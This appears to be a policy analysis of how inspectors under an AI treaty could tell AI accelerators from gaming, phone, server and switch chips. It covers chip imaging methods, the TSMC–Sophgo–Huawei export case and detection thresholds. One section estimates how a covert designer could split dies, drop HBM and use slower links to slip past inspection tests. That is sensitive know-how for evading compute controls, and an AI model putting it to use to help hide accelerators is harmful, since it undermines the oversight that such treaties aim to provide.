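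*Overcoming Data Scarcity and Confidentiality in Hardware Assurance via Synthetic Generation* (2026) describes deep learning as better than older image processing at picking out circuit structures, but accuracy is still a challenge. Training data is scarce because chip images are trade secrets. One way around the secrecy is federated learning, in which each company trains a shared model on its own images and passes on only the changes to the model. *Potentials and Pitfalls of Applying Federated Learning in Hardware Assurance* (2026) applies this to electron-microscope images of chips, apparently for the first time. A treaty body might need something similar, since foundries would be reluctant to hand over images of their customers' designs.

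Arithmetic seems to be one of the easier functions to recognise in a netlist. Karadağ and colleagues describe programs that find adders by their pattern of XOR gates. Others match groups of gates to a library of known circuits, and formal methods can then prove that a group and its match compute the same function. A multiplier consists largely of adders, so these methods should suit accelerators. But nearly all of them assume an error-free netlist, and some authors tested theirs only on simplified circuits. Karadağ and colleagues could reproduce the key results of only seven of the 187 papers, mainly because most had no public code or data.

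If the inspector has the design file, the software only has to compare the images with it. Puschner, Moos and colleagues tested this in 2023 on four chips from the 90- to 28-nanometre generations. One team made 40 small changes to the layouts, and another found 37 of them by comparing the layouts with the silicon. All three misses were on the 28-nanometre chip. If a factory declared a phone processor but made an accelerator, the chip would differ from the file almost everywhere, so the swap would be far easier to detect.

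None of these experiments involved sorting whole chips by purpose. People already do this by eye, as in the labelled photographs of Huawei's Ascend dies, where the AI cores are clear enough to count. Many die photographs are public, so it would take little work to measure how often people or software mistake a gaming GPU for an accelerator, but no one seems to have published such a test.

Field-programmable chips are an exception to all of this, because their silicon looks the same whatever circuit the customer loads onto it.

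### X-ray images of the wiring

X-rays pass through both silicon and metal, so an inspector can use them to image a chip's layers without removing any. The sharpest X-ray method is ptychography. A coherent X-ray beam illuminates overlapping spots on the chip, a detector records how the rays scatter, and a computer reconstructs the image from those patterns. Because no lens forms the image, lens quality doesn't limit the detail. Rotating the chip between scans makes it possible to build a 3D image.

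According to *Attentional Ptycho-Tomography (APT) for three-dimensional nanoscale X-ray imaging* (2022), Holler and colleagues used this method to image 22-nanometre chips at a resolution of 14.6 nanometres. They later imaged 16-nanometre chips at a resolution of 18.9 nanometres with laminography, a variant that tilts the sample, which suits flat objects. In 2024 researchers at the Paul Scherrer Institute in Switzerland reached a resolution of about 4 nanometres on a 7-nanometre-class chip, but their sample was only a few micrometres across.

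Such detail would be enough to identify a multiplier, but the method is slow and the equipment is rare. *Design of a 3000-pixel transition-edge sensor x-ray spectrometer for microcircuit tomography* (2022) explains that the beam it needs typically comes only from a synchrotron, a large ring of fast electrons. The paper proposes a laboratory version, in which the beam of an electron microscope produces X-rays right beside the layer of interest. Machine learning may also make the method faster. *Accelerated deep self-supervised ptycho-laminography for three-dimensional nanoscale imaging of integrated circuits* (2023) reports time savings of up to 9.57-fold.

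In the laboratory version, the chip stops working during preparation, but the measurement doesn't destroy it, so a second laboratory can repeat the scan if the result is disputed. If analysts strip a chip layer by layer, only the first laboratory's pictures remain.

### X-rays of a finished package

Inspectors can examine a finished package with the kind of X-ray machine that electronics factories use to check solder joints. Solder and copper show up in the images, but silicon is barely visible. Inspectors can count the dies and estimate their sizes from the bumps under each one. An HBM stack also has bumps between its layers, so inspectors can count the layers by scanning the stack from many angles. The machine can resolve details of tens of micrometres across a whole package, or about a micrometre over a small area, and the chip still works afterwards.

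An X-ray image doesn't show multipliers, on-chip memory, which parts the maker has switched off (such as the H100's unused sixth memory stack), or whether the chip works at all. *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi et al., 2025) alleges that companies including CoAsia Electronics and Faraday supplied China with non-functional chips that had HBM attached. If so, the buyers presumably wanted the memory, and these packages might well look like accelerators in an X-ray image.

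The table compares the methods. The figures for light, infrared and package X-rays are approximate, as is the time for ptychography.

| Method | Finest detail | Time | Sample afterwards | What it shows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light microscope on the wafer | 0.5 µm | minutes | intact | die area, spacing of connections |
| Infrared through the back | 0.8 µm, or 0.2 µm with a lens on the chip | minutes to hours | intact | die area, SRAM blocks, repeated compute blocks, interfaces at the edge |
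| Layer removal and electron microscopy | a few nm | weeks to months | destroyed | all five features |
| X-ray ptychography | about 4 to 19 nm | days for a tiny part of a die | usually dead, but available for another scan | circuits in the scanned part |
| Package X-ray | 1 µm to tens of µm | minutes to hours | intact | number and size of dies, HBM stacks |

### Wiring on the back and dies on top of each other

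Infrared inspection requires a back surface without metal, and the newest manufacturing processes put metal there. Most chips receive power through the same front layers that carry signals. With backside power delivery, the factory bonds the front of the wafer to a blank one, grinds away nearly all the original silicon and lays the power wiring on the exposed back. The transistors then lie between two sets of metal layers, which block infrared light from both sides. Intel already makes processors this way, and TSMC plans to do so with its A16 process. Analysts can still strip such a chip, but they have to remove more layers to reach the transistors.

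Stacked dies cause a similar problem. Infrared light shone through the top of AMD's MI300X reaches the compute dies, but their wiring hides the cache and the HBM interfaces in the dies underneath. An ordinary X-ray passes through the whole stack, so the metal from all the dies overlaps in one image. Some manufacturers also join dies copper to copper without solder, which reduces contrast in a package X-ray.

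An inspector therefore gets the best view before assembly, while each die is still on its own wafer.

### The dies TSMC made for Sophgo

TSMC had both the design file and the wafers, more than most inspectors could expect to have, when it made what turned out to be a Huawei AI chip. US rules have barred TSMC from supplying Huawei without a licence since 2020. The order came from Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer allied with the bitcoin-mining hardware maker Bitmain. TechSpot, citing Reuters, reported that Huawei gave the design to Sophgo, which passed it to TSMC.

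In autumn 2024, TechInsights took apart Huawei's Ascend 910B and found a die that appeared, from its manufacturing details, to come from TSMC. The Japan Times (2025) carried a Reuters report in which two unnamed sources later said that it matched the die TSMC had made for Sophgo. TSMC stopped shipping to Sophgo, contacted the US Commerce Department and said that it had not supplied Huawei since September 2020. Sophgo denied any direct or indirect business relationship with Huawei and said it had sent TSMC a report to show this. In January 2025, the Commerce Department put Sophgo on its Entity List of companies that need a licence to receive US technology.

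Lennart Heim, a researcher at RAND, estimated that TSMC had made nearly three million dies that matched Sophgo's design, according to heise online's *TSMC faces billion-dollar US fine for alleged chip deliveries to Huawei*. Patel and colleagues estimate that over 2.9 million dies reached Huawei, though the two estimates may not be independent. They think Huawei's production in 2024 and 2025 would have been much lower without these dies.

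A wafer has room for about 80 dies of this size, so 2.9 million dies would need about 36,000 wafers even if every die worked. At the 910C's rated speed, those dies would provide as much computing power as about 1.2 million H100s, if Huawei had enough memory to go with them.

In April 2025, Reuters' sources said that TSMC might have to pay $1 billion or more to settle the US investigation. Tom's Hardware's *TSMC faces $1 billion US fine for making chips for blacklisted Huawei* explains that the rules allow a penalty of up to twice the value of the transactions, so a fine of that size implies sales of at least $500 million. Several outlets compared the case to that of Seagate, which agreed to pay $300 million in 2023 over $1.1 billion of hard drives sold to Huawei. Cao (2025) noted in *TSMC Could Face $1B or More Fine From US Investigation* that it was unclear how or when the case would end.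 Neither TSMC nor the Commerce Department appears to have announced a settlement by late November 2026.

### Why the foundry did not stop the order

TSMC could probably tell what the chip was, because the die was about 665 mm² and had rows of identical AI cores and interfaces to HBM. By the area method that US officials later adopted, it counts as about 60 billion transistors. Tom's Hardware argues that a foundry cannot determine who originally developed a design or what it is for, which seems too strong for this die. Tom's Hardware also says that so large a chip from a little-known company with ties to a maker of mining hardware should probably have raised alarms.

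Recognising an AI accelerator might not have been enough to show that the order was illegal, though. Sophgo designed its own AI processors, so an order for one was not strange. The 600 GB/s link condition was also in force until October 2023, and the 910C's 780 GB/s comes to only about 390 GB/s per die. On these figures, TSMC could have made the single die for an ordinary Chinese customer without a licence in the first year of the controls, but the sale was illegal that year because the chip was for Huawei.

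In January 2025, BIS said that restrictive contracts and the difficulty of judging performance from a design file also gave foundries reasons not to look closely. Both reasons may apply here, but BIS was describing foundries in general, and the terms of Sophgo's contract are not public.

An inspector cannot reliably judge the performance of a borderline chip from its layout, which does not show the clock speed or how many blocks the customer will switch off. BIS noted that companies trying to divert chips may misstate the chips' performance.

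The point about contracts is more about whether a foundry may search its customers' layouts than whether it can. Foundry software already processes every shape in a layout to check it against the manufacturing rules and prepare the masks. TSMC had also made the original Ascend 910 for Huawei, so in principle it could have searched new layouts for similar blocks. It is not known whether TSMC still had the 910's layout files or could lawfully use them for this. Moving a design to a different manufacturing process can also change its layout so much that a simple search would miss the resemblance.

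The evidence points most strongly to a failure to know the customer. BIS reported persistent efforts to get round its controls through intermediaries and shell companies. Patel and colleagues blame poor screening and believe the problem has continued. They think TSMC also made Huawei's KunPeng 930 server processor and probably its networking switches. Even an inspector who could recognise every AI accelerator would pass both chips, because neither is an accelerator.

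According to Tom's Hardware, TSMC has since become more careful, and in 2025 it dropped PowerAIR, a Singapore customer, after an internal investigation. The Vanguard USA's *TSMC Reportedly Holds Shipments Under New BIS Chip Rule* (2026) reports that the November 2026 change to the foundry rule affects designers based in China and some other countries, unless they are approved or authorized.

Under a treaty that counted all accelerators, whoever owned them, inspectors would not have needed to uncover Huawei's role. Sophgo's order was on TSMC's books, and an inspector checking the wafers would have found tens of thousands of them carrying very large dies with HBM interfaces.

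## Telling AI accelerators from graphics, network, phone and server chips

No single feature separates the four accelerators in the comparison set from the four other chips. Combining features works better, but gaming GPUs are still hard to distinguish because NVIDIA puts the same die into gaming cards and data-centre cards.

The table lists the five features for all eight chips. It uses total processing performance (TPP), the US measure of computing power, as a proxy for the matrix-multiply arrays. For chips with several kinds of on-chip memory, the SRAM column counts only the largest shared cache.

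| Chip | Largest die (mm²) | Transistors in package (billions) | TPP | On-chip SRAM (MB) | High-bandwidth memory (HBM) | Links, both directions (GB/s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA H100 | 814 | 80 | 15,832 | 50 | yes | 900 |
| NVIDIA Rubin | close to 858 | 336 | above 54,000 | unknown | yes | 3,600 |
| Huawei Ascend 910C | about 665 | about 120 (estimated) | 12,800 | unknown | yes | about 780 |
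| Groq LPU, first generation | 725 | 26.8 | 6,000 | 231 | no | 480 |
| NVIDIA GB202 (gaming) | 750 | 92.2 | about 6,700 | 96 | no | 128 |
| Broadcom Tomahawk 6 (switch) | unpublished | unpublished | close to zero | unpublished | no | 25,600 |
| Apple A19 Pro (phone) | about 99 | about 22 (estimated) | about 280 (neural engine only) | a few tens | no | a few |
| AMD EPYC 9005 (server) | about 400 | about 145 | about 700 | 512 | no | about 1,000 |

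### Three tests on the eight chips

An area test might flag any chip with a die above 600 mm². A transistor test can use either the 2023 US warning sign of over 50 billion transistors with HBM or the 2025 foundry level of 30 billion. A third test flags any chip with a performance density of at least 5.92, the main US limit.

| Test | Accelerators it misses | Other chips it flags |
|---|---|---|
| A die above 600 mm² | none | GB202, perhaps Tomahawk 6 |
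| Over 50 billion transistors, with HBM | Groq | none |
| 30 billion transistors or more | Groq | GB202, EPYC, almost certainly Tomahawk 6 |
| Performance density of 5.92 or more | none | GB202, perhaps A19 Pro |

The 2023 warning sign does best, with one error, partly because of the chips chosen. It would also miss two current accelerators that lack HBM, Huawei's Ascend 950PR and the Groq 3. The area test would also miss the Ascend 950PR, because its dies are only about 400 mm².

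Performance density flags both of those chips, but it could also flag phone chips. The A19 Pro's neural engine alone gives it a density of 2.8. If the matrix units in its graphics cores raised its TPP to about 590, a little over twice the neural engine's figure, the chip would reach the density limit of 5.92. The US rule avoids this by applying the limit only to chips with a TPP of at least 1,600.

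Gaming chips easily exceed that minimum. The figures in NVIDIA's description of its RTX 50 series give a density of 7.5 for the mid-range RTX 5070, 8.9 for the RTX 5090 and 9.5 for the RTX 5080. Raising the limit to 10 would exclude all three, but also the Ascend 910C, at 9.6, and Groq's chip, at 8.3. The RTX 5080 and the Ascend 910C are so close in density that no threshold could reliably separate gaming cards from accelerators.

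A fixed limit also becomes outdated. In 2020, NVIDIA's top gaming card, the RTX 3090, had a density of only 3.6 and its data-centre chip, the A100, had 6.04, so a limit of 5.92 would have separated them. The limit also misses older accelerators. In Goujon and Kleinhans's table, NVIDIA's V100 has a density of 2.45, Google's TPUv3 3.04 and AMD's MI250 3.76. Of the three, only the MI250 has a TPP above 4,800, which brings it under the US rule regardless of density.

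### A gaming GPU beside a data-centre GPU

TSMC makes the RTX 5090's GB202 chip and the H100 on processes from the same family, and both chips consist mostly of repeated compute blocks that contain tensor cores. The table compares them.

| | GB202 in the RTX 5090 | H100 |
|---|---|---|
| Tensor cores, active and total | 680 of 768 | 528 of 576 |
| 16-bit multiply-accumulates per tensor core per cycle | 128 | 512 |
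| TPP per mm² | 8.9 | 19.5 |
| Ray-tracing cores, active and total | 170 of 192 | none |
| Display outputs | yes | none |
| Memory connections | sixteen controllers for graphics memory | six HBM sites, five in use |
| NVLink | none | 18 connections |

The gaming chip has a third more tensor cores, but NVIDIA's speed and clock figures imply that each does only a quarter as much work per clock cycle. The inspector would therefore have to measure the arrays as well as count them.

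Support for narrow number formats doesn't distinguish AI accelerators from graphics chips either, because GB202 also supports 4-bit floating-point arithmetic. NVIDIA says games now use neural networks to generate most of the pixels a player sees, and the chip has a processor that schedules AI models alongside graphics work. Matrix arithmetic makes gaming GPUs better for games, so this overlap will probably grow.

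Graphics hardware distinguishes GB202 from the H100 better. GB202 has raster engines, which work out which pixels each triangle of a 3D scene covers, and ray-tracing cores, which follow beams of light through the scene. Neither does much for a language model. The H100 has no ray-tracing cores and can run graphics programs on only a small part of the chip. But it has texture units, which look up the colours and patterns on a surface, so not every graphics circuit is proof of a gaming chip.

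The H100 die is easiest to tell from the gaming die at its edges, because only the H100 has the microbumps that HBM needs. An inspector with a light microscope and a bumped wafer could do this in minutes. Working out where a gaming die will go after it leaves the factory is much harder.

### One die, two products

AD102 is the chip in the RTX 4090, NVIDIA's top gaming card before the RTX 5090. NVIDIA's description of that generation, Ada, also lists the chip in the L40, a data-centre card. AD102 has 76.3 billion transistors on 608.5 mm². It has 144 compute blocks and 576 tensor cores, as many of each as the H100, but its tensor cores are a quarter as powerful.

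AD104, a smaller chip from the same generation, is also used in both gaming and data-centre cards. The table shows one card of each kind for each die. The TPP and density figures are calculated from NVIDIA's speeds without sparsity.

| Card | Die | Market | Active tensor cores | Memory | TPP | Density | Control under the October 2023 limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTX 4090 | AD102 | gaming | 512 | 24 GB | 5,285 | 8.7 | upper level |
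| L40 | AD102 | data centre | 568 | 48 GB | 2,896 | 4.8 | lower level |
| RTX 4070 Ti | AD104 | gaming | 240 | 12 GB | 2,566 | 8.7 | none |
| L4 | AD104 | data centre | 232 | 24 GB | 1,936 | 6.6 | upper level |

The L4, the slowest card in the table, is subject to the same level of control as the fastest. The RTX 4070 Ti uses the same chip as the L4 and does a third more arithmetic, but neither level of control applies to it because NVIDIA sells it to gamers.

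The L40 has more active tensor cores than the RTX 4090 and runs at nearly the same clock speed, but NVIDIA lists its 8-bit speed as little more than half the RTX 4090's. NVIDIA doesn't explain the difference in its document. It could be a deliberate limit or a more cautious way of stating the speed. At the RTX 4090's rate per core, the L40 would have a TPP of about 5,800. The L40S, a later data-centre card with the same die, has a TPP above 4,800, since NVIDIA named it among the products that the US government restricted at that threshold.

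NVIDIA also uses the GB202 chip in both the RTX 5090 and the RTX PRO 6000 Blackwell. The RTX 5090 has 170 of the chip's 192 compute blocks active and the RTX PRO 6000 has 188, according to Chips and Cheese's *Blackwell*. In its data sheet, NVIDIA markets the server edition of the RTX PRO 6000 for AI inference as well as 3D graphics and video. At the RTX 5090's clock speed, the RTX PRO 6000 would have a total processing performance (TPP) of about 7,400.

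A data-centre card isn't necessarily an AI card. TechPowerUp lists another AD102 product, the L40G, with three DisplayPort outputs and a note linking it to GeForce Now, NVIDIA's service for streaming games from data centres. An inspector looking only at physical features would put the L40G in the same category as the L40S, which runs AI models, and the RTX 4090, a card for gaming PCs.

### Why the law asks how a company markets a chip

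The October 2023 export rule deals with this overlap by exempting a chip with a TPP below 4,800 if its maker has not "designed or marketed" it for data centres. Above 4,800, the chip's intended use makes no difference.

The rule confused even companies and journalists who followed it closely. Nvidia first warned investors that the RTX 4090 would need a licence. Days later the government brought forward the rule's effective date, and OC3D's *RTX 4090 Unbanned* quoted a company filing that said the earlier date applied to products with a TPP of 4,800 or more "and designed or marketed for datacenters". The filing listed five products, including the L40S but not the RTX 4090, so TechSpot's *Nvidia RTX 4090 looks to have escaped China ban* concluded that the card appeared to be exempt.

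The RTX 4090 was probably not exempt. *BIS Strengthens Export Controls Targeting China's Acquisition of Semiconductor Equipment*, an alert from the law firm Wiley, explains that a chip has to meet both conditions to be exempt. The RTX 4090 fails one of them because its TPP is 5,285. The filing seems to have described only the products for which the rule took effect early. Tom's Hardware's *No, Nvidia Isn't Breaking GPU Sanctions Against China, Says Analyst* later reported that the Commerce Department had listed non-data-centre products that needed a licence for China, and that the RTX 4090 seemed to be one of them. Nvidia then made the RTX 4090D, which is under the limit and which it could sell in China, according to PC Gamer's *US Gov sanctions won't impact Nvidia's RTX 4090D shipping to China*.

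Officials also had trouble defining the phrase. When the rule came out, they asked the public how to define more precisely which chips were "not designed or marketed for use in datacenters", as Goujon and Kleinhans note. In practice they rely on documents. One licence exception requires the exporter to notify the US government before shipping, and the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) asks that the notification include the chip's TPP, its performance density and a data sheet or other document showing whether the maker designed or marketed it for data centres or for consumers.

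Foundries have no such document for an unfinished wafer from an unfamiliar customer, so the 2025 foundry rule makes them presume the chip's purpose as well as its performance.

With this criterion, BIS in effect admits that the physical measures in the rule cannot separate a gaming GPU from an AI accelerator. BIS could have added a physical condition, such as the presence of ray-tracing cores or the absence of HBM, but that would also have cleared the L40S and the RTX PRO 6000, which companies buy for AI.

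Marketing is a reasonable criterion for commercial chips. NVIDIA has to advertise its products to sell them, so it can't easily pretend in public that a data-centre card is for gamers. The criterion is much weaker against a covert programme, because a state that makes accelerators secretly will not publish an honest data sheet. Treaty inspectors would then have to rely on the chips' physical features.

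### How useful gaming GPUs are for AI

The best evidence that AI developers can use gaming chips comes from NVIDIA's own sales material. NVIDIA (2023) reports that eight L40S cards were 1.7 times as fast as eight A100s at fine-tuning a GPT-type language model and 1.2 times as fast at generating images. The company had a reason to make the L40S look good, and the fine-tuning method it chose, LoRA, trains only a small set of added weights. The chips therefore have fewer updates to exchange, which favours cards without fast links.

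HotHardware's *US Walks Back Stern Warning To NVIDIA Over China-Bound AI Chips* reported that companies short of data-centre GPUs had also been stripping down RTX 4090 gaming cards for AI use. This shows that the cards are worth the trouble when better chips are hard to get, but it doesn't show how well they perform.

An H100 has roughly 2.4 times the TPP of an RTX 5090, 1.9 times the memory bandwidth and, in its 80 GB version, 2.5 times the memory capacity. If links between chips did not matter, a buyer would need two or three of the gaming cards to match one H100.

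Link speed matters when several chips share every layer of a model. In the earlier example with eight H100s, each layer takes 0.9 milliseconds of arithmetic and 0.5 milliseconds of communication. Eight RTX 5090s would need about 2.1 milliseconds for the arithmetic and 3.7 to exchange the same data over PCIe. The total rises from 1.4 to 5.8 milliseconds, so the gaming cards would run at about a quarter of the H100s' speed. Methods that need less communication would narrow the gap.

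Gaming cards also need almost twice as much electricity for the same TPP, so a secret training site built from them would be easier to find from its power use. Matching the peak arithmetic of 10,000 H100s would take about 23,600 RTX 5090s. At up to 575 watts each, the RTX 5090s would draw 13.6 megawatts before counting cooling, against 7 megawatts for the H100s at up to 700 watts each. Koopmanschap and Barten treat 10 megawatts, enough for about 10,000 H100s, as the size above which satellites reliably find a data centre.

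Running trained models depends much less on links between chips than training does, so a gaming die is a reasonable substitute for an accelerator in this work. The RTX 5090's 32 GB of memory limits the size of the model it can run, but NVIDIA's RTX PRO 6000 uses the same die with 96 GB, which removes much of that limit.

In their July 2026 treaty paper, Koopmanschap and Barten consider only AI accelerators. They leave it to further research whether consumer GPUs and ordinary processors could be used to break an agreement. That is a fair way to limit a first study, but the question will matter more if the amount of computing needed for a dangerous model falls, which they think may happen, because smaller totals are easier to assemble from cards that anyone can buy.

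### When most wafers are harmless

Even a good test gives many false alarms when accelerators are rare. Suppose a group of factories makes 10,000 wafers, 100 of which carry AI accelerators, and an inspector has a test that is right 95 per cent of the time on both kinds of wafer. The test would correctly flag about 95 accelerator wafers and wrongly flag about 495 others. The wafer counts and the test's accuracy are assumptions, since nobody has published error rates for such a test.

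The test flags 95 of the 100 AI wafers. It also wrongly flags 5 per cent of the 9,900 others, or 495, so only 16 per cent of the 590 wafers it flags are AI wafers.

A second test that is also right 95 per cent of the time can help a great deal, or not at all if it makes the same mistakes as the first. The table shows the results when the inspector acts only on wafers that both tests flag. The middle case assumes that, among wafers flagged by the first test, the second also flags 30 per cent of the harmless ones and 97 per cent of the AI ones.

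| Second test | AI wafers flagged by both | Harmless wafers flagged by both | AI share of flagged wafers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Makes the same mistakes | 95 | 495 | 16% |
| Partly independent | 92 | about 149 | 38% |
| Fully independent | 90 | 25 | 78% |

An inspector gains most from combining tests that fail on different chips. Die area and the official transistor count are almost the same test, because the rule calculates the count from the area. Adding performance density helps rule out server processors, but all three tests wrongly flag the graphics chip GB202 as an accelerator. Checking for connections to high-bandwidth memory (HBM) would clear GB202, but it would miss accelerators that use other kinds of memory.

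Requiring two positive results also makes evasion easier, because a designer has to fool only one of the tests. If a covert design has an independent 50 per cent chance of fooling each test, both will flag it 25 per cent of the time, and at least one will flag it 75 per cent of the time. Acting on a single positive result would raise the number of harmless wafers flagged to about 965. Inspectors would probably accept that if they fear a hidden programme, but not if they mainly want to avoid disrupting factories.

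Inspectors could reduce the work by testing each design instead of each wafer, since wafers of the same design will usually give the same result. If each design accounts for 50 wafers, the 10,000 wafers contain 200 designs, of which two are accelerators. A 5 per cent error rate then produces about ten false alarms, which a small team could resolve by close examination. After that, inspectors only have to confirm that later wafers match a design on file.

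The share of AI wafers also varies by factory. If 20 per cent of the 10,000 wafers were AI wafers, the same test would flag 1,900 of them and 400 others, so 83 per cent of the flagged wafers would be AI wafers. The 1 per cent case is closer to a plant that mostly makes phone chips, or to a search for undeclared accelerators at a plant where the inspector has already counted the declared ones.

### Changing several features at once

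A designer who wanted an accelerator to pass these tests would have to change more than one feature. The performance losses from these changes do not simply multiply, since a chip with less arithmetic capacity also needs less memory bandwidth. The figures in earlier sections give a rough idea of how much of an H100's performance would remain.

| Change, each added to the ones above | TPP the chip can use | Speed when eight chips share each layer |
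|---|---|---|
| None | 15,832 | 100% |
| Eight dies of about 100 mm² instead of one | about 11,900 | about 83% |
| Graphics memory instead of HBM | about 9,700 | about 71% |
| PCIe instead of NVLink | about 9,700 | about 27% |

Splitting the chip loses about a quarter of its silicon, but slow links harm training the most. Methods that send less data would undo part of that harm. The estimate also leaves out the cost of a larger package and the engineering work.

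This is a serious handicap for training, particularly since the H100 dates from 2022 and newer chips are several times as powerful. The same design might keep about 60 per cent of its speed when running trained models, and it would resemble products that companies already sell for commercial reasons.

On the wafer, each small die would be about the size of a phone processor and have no HBM connections or long-distance links. Its density would still be about 12, over four times that of the whole A19 Pro with only its neural engine counted. Under infrared light, repeated compute blocks with small memories beside them would cover most of the die, whereas a phone processor has large areas for its main processor, graphics and camera circuits. The die would also need connections to its neighbours along its edges. The compute dies in an EPYC have such connections too, but each is dominated by one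 big cache and has few multipliers.

Anyone who could see the transistor layer could identify the chip as an AI accelerator from its combination of dense arithmetic, scattered memory and links to neighbouring dies. The size and transistor count of each die would not reveal this. An X-ray of the finished package would show eight identical dies, which together would hold about 110 billion transistors by the official method.

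Gaming GPUs are the only ordinary chips in the comparison set with arithmetic density similar to that of AI accelerators. A designer could try to disguise an accelerator as a gaming GPU by including real graphics hardware, but that hardware takes up space. The disguised chip's arithmetic density would be roughly that of GB202, a gaming GPU that does less than half as much AI arithmetic per square millimetre as the H100. A state willing to accept that loss could use gaming cards without disguising anything, and may be able to buy them openly.

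### Where "easily differentiated" holds

The claim about smartphone chips in the notes to the draft treaty on the *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* site is correct. The A19 Pro is far smaller than the H100, has far slower arithmetic and links, and has no HBM.

An inspector can also tell server processors and switch chips from AI accelerators, but only by seeing inside the die or having a reliable figure for how much arithmetic it can do. These chips can match an accelerator in transistors, on-chip memory or link speed, but they don't have many multipliers. Small accelerator dies need the same check because their size doesn't set them apart from other chips.

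Large HBM capacity distinguishes the H100, Rubin and the Ascend 910C from gaming GPUs such as GB202, which have no HBM. Groq's chip and the Ascend 950PR also lack HBM, and their matrix-multiply components don't distinguish them because gaming GPUs have those too. An inspector could recognise these two accelerators by their layout.

An inspector cannot tell the L40S or the RTX PRO 6000 from a graphics chip by the die, because each shares its die with a gaming card. The finished cards differ in memory capacity, cooling and the number of active blocks, so an inspector could tell them apart after assembly, but a buyer can still run AI on the gaming version.

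The notes' prediction that monitoring would have small side effects is plausible if a treaty excludes gaming GPUs, but excluding them would leave a gap in coverage that is modest for training and wide for running models. If the treaty covers them, as the draft's list of examples suggests, inspectors would be following a consumer product into shops and homes. A treaty could instead exempt small purchases and record large ones. An order of 1,000 RTX 5090s has about the same total TPP as 420 H100s, and sales records would reveal such an order more easily than any feature of the chip would.
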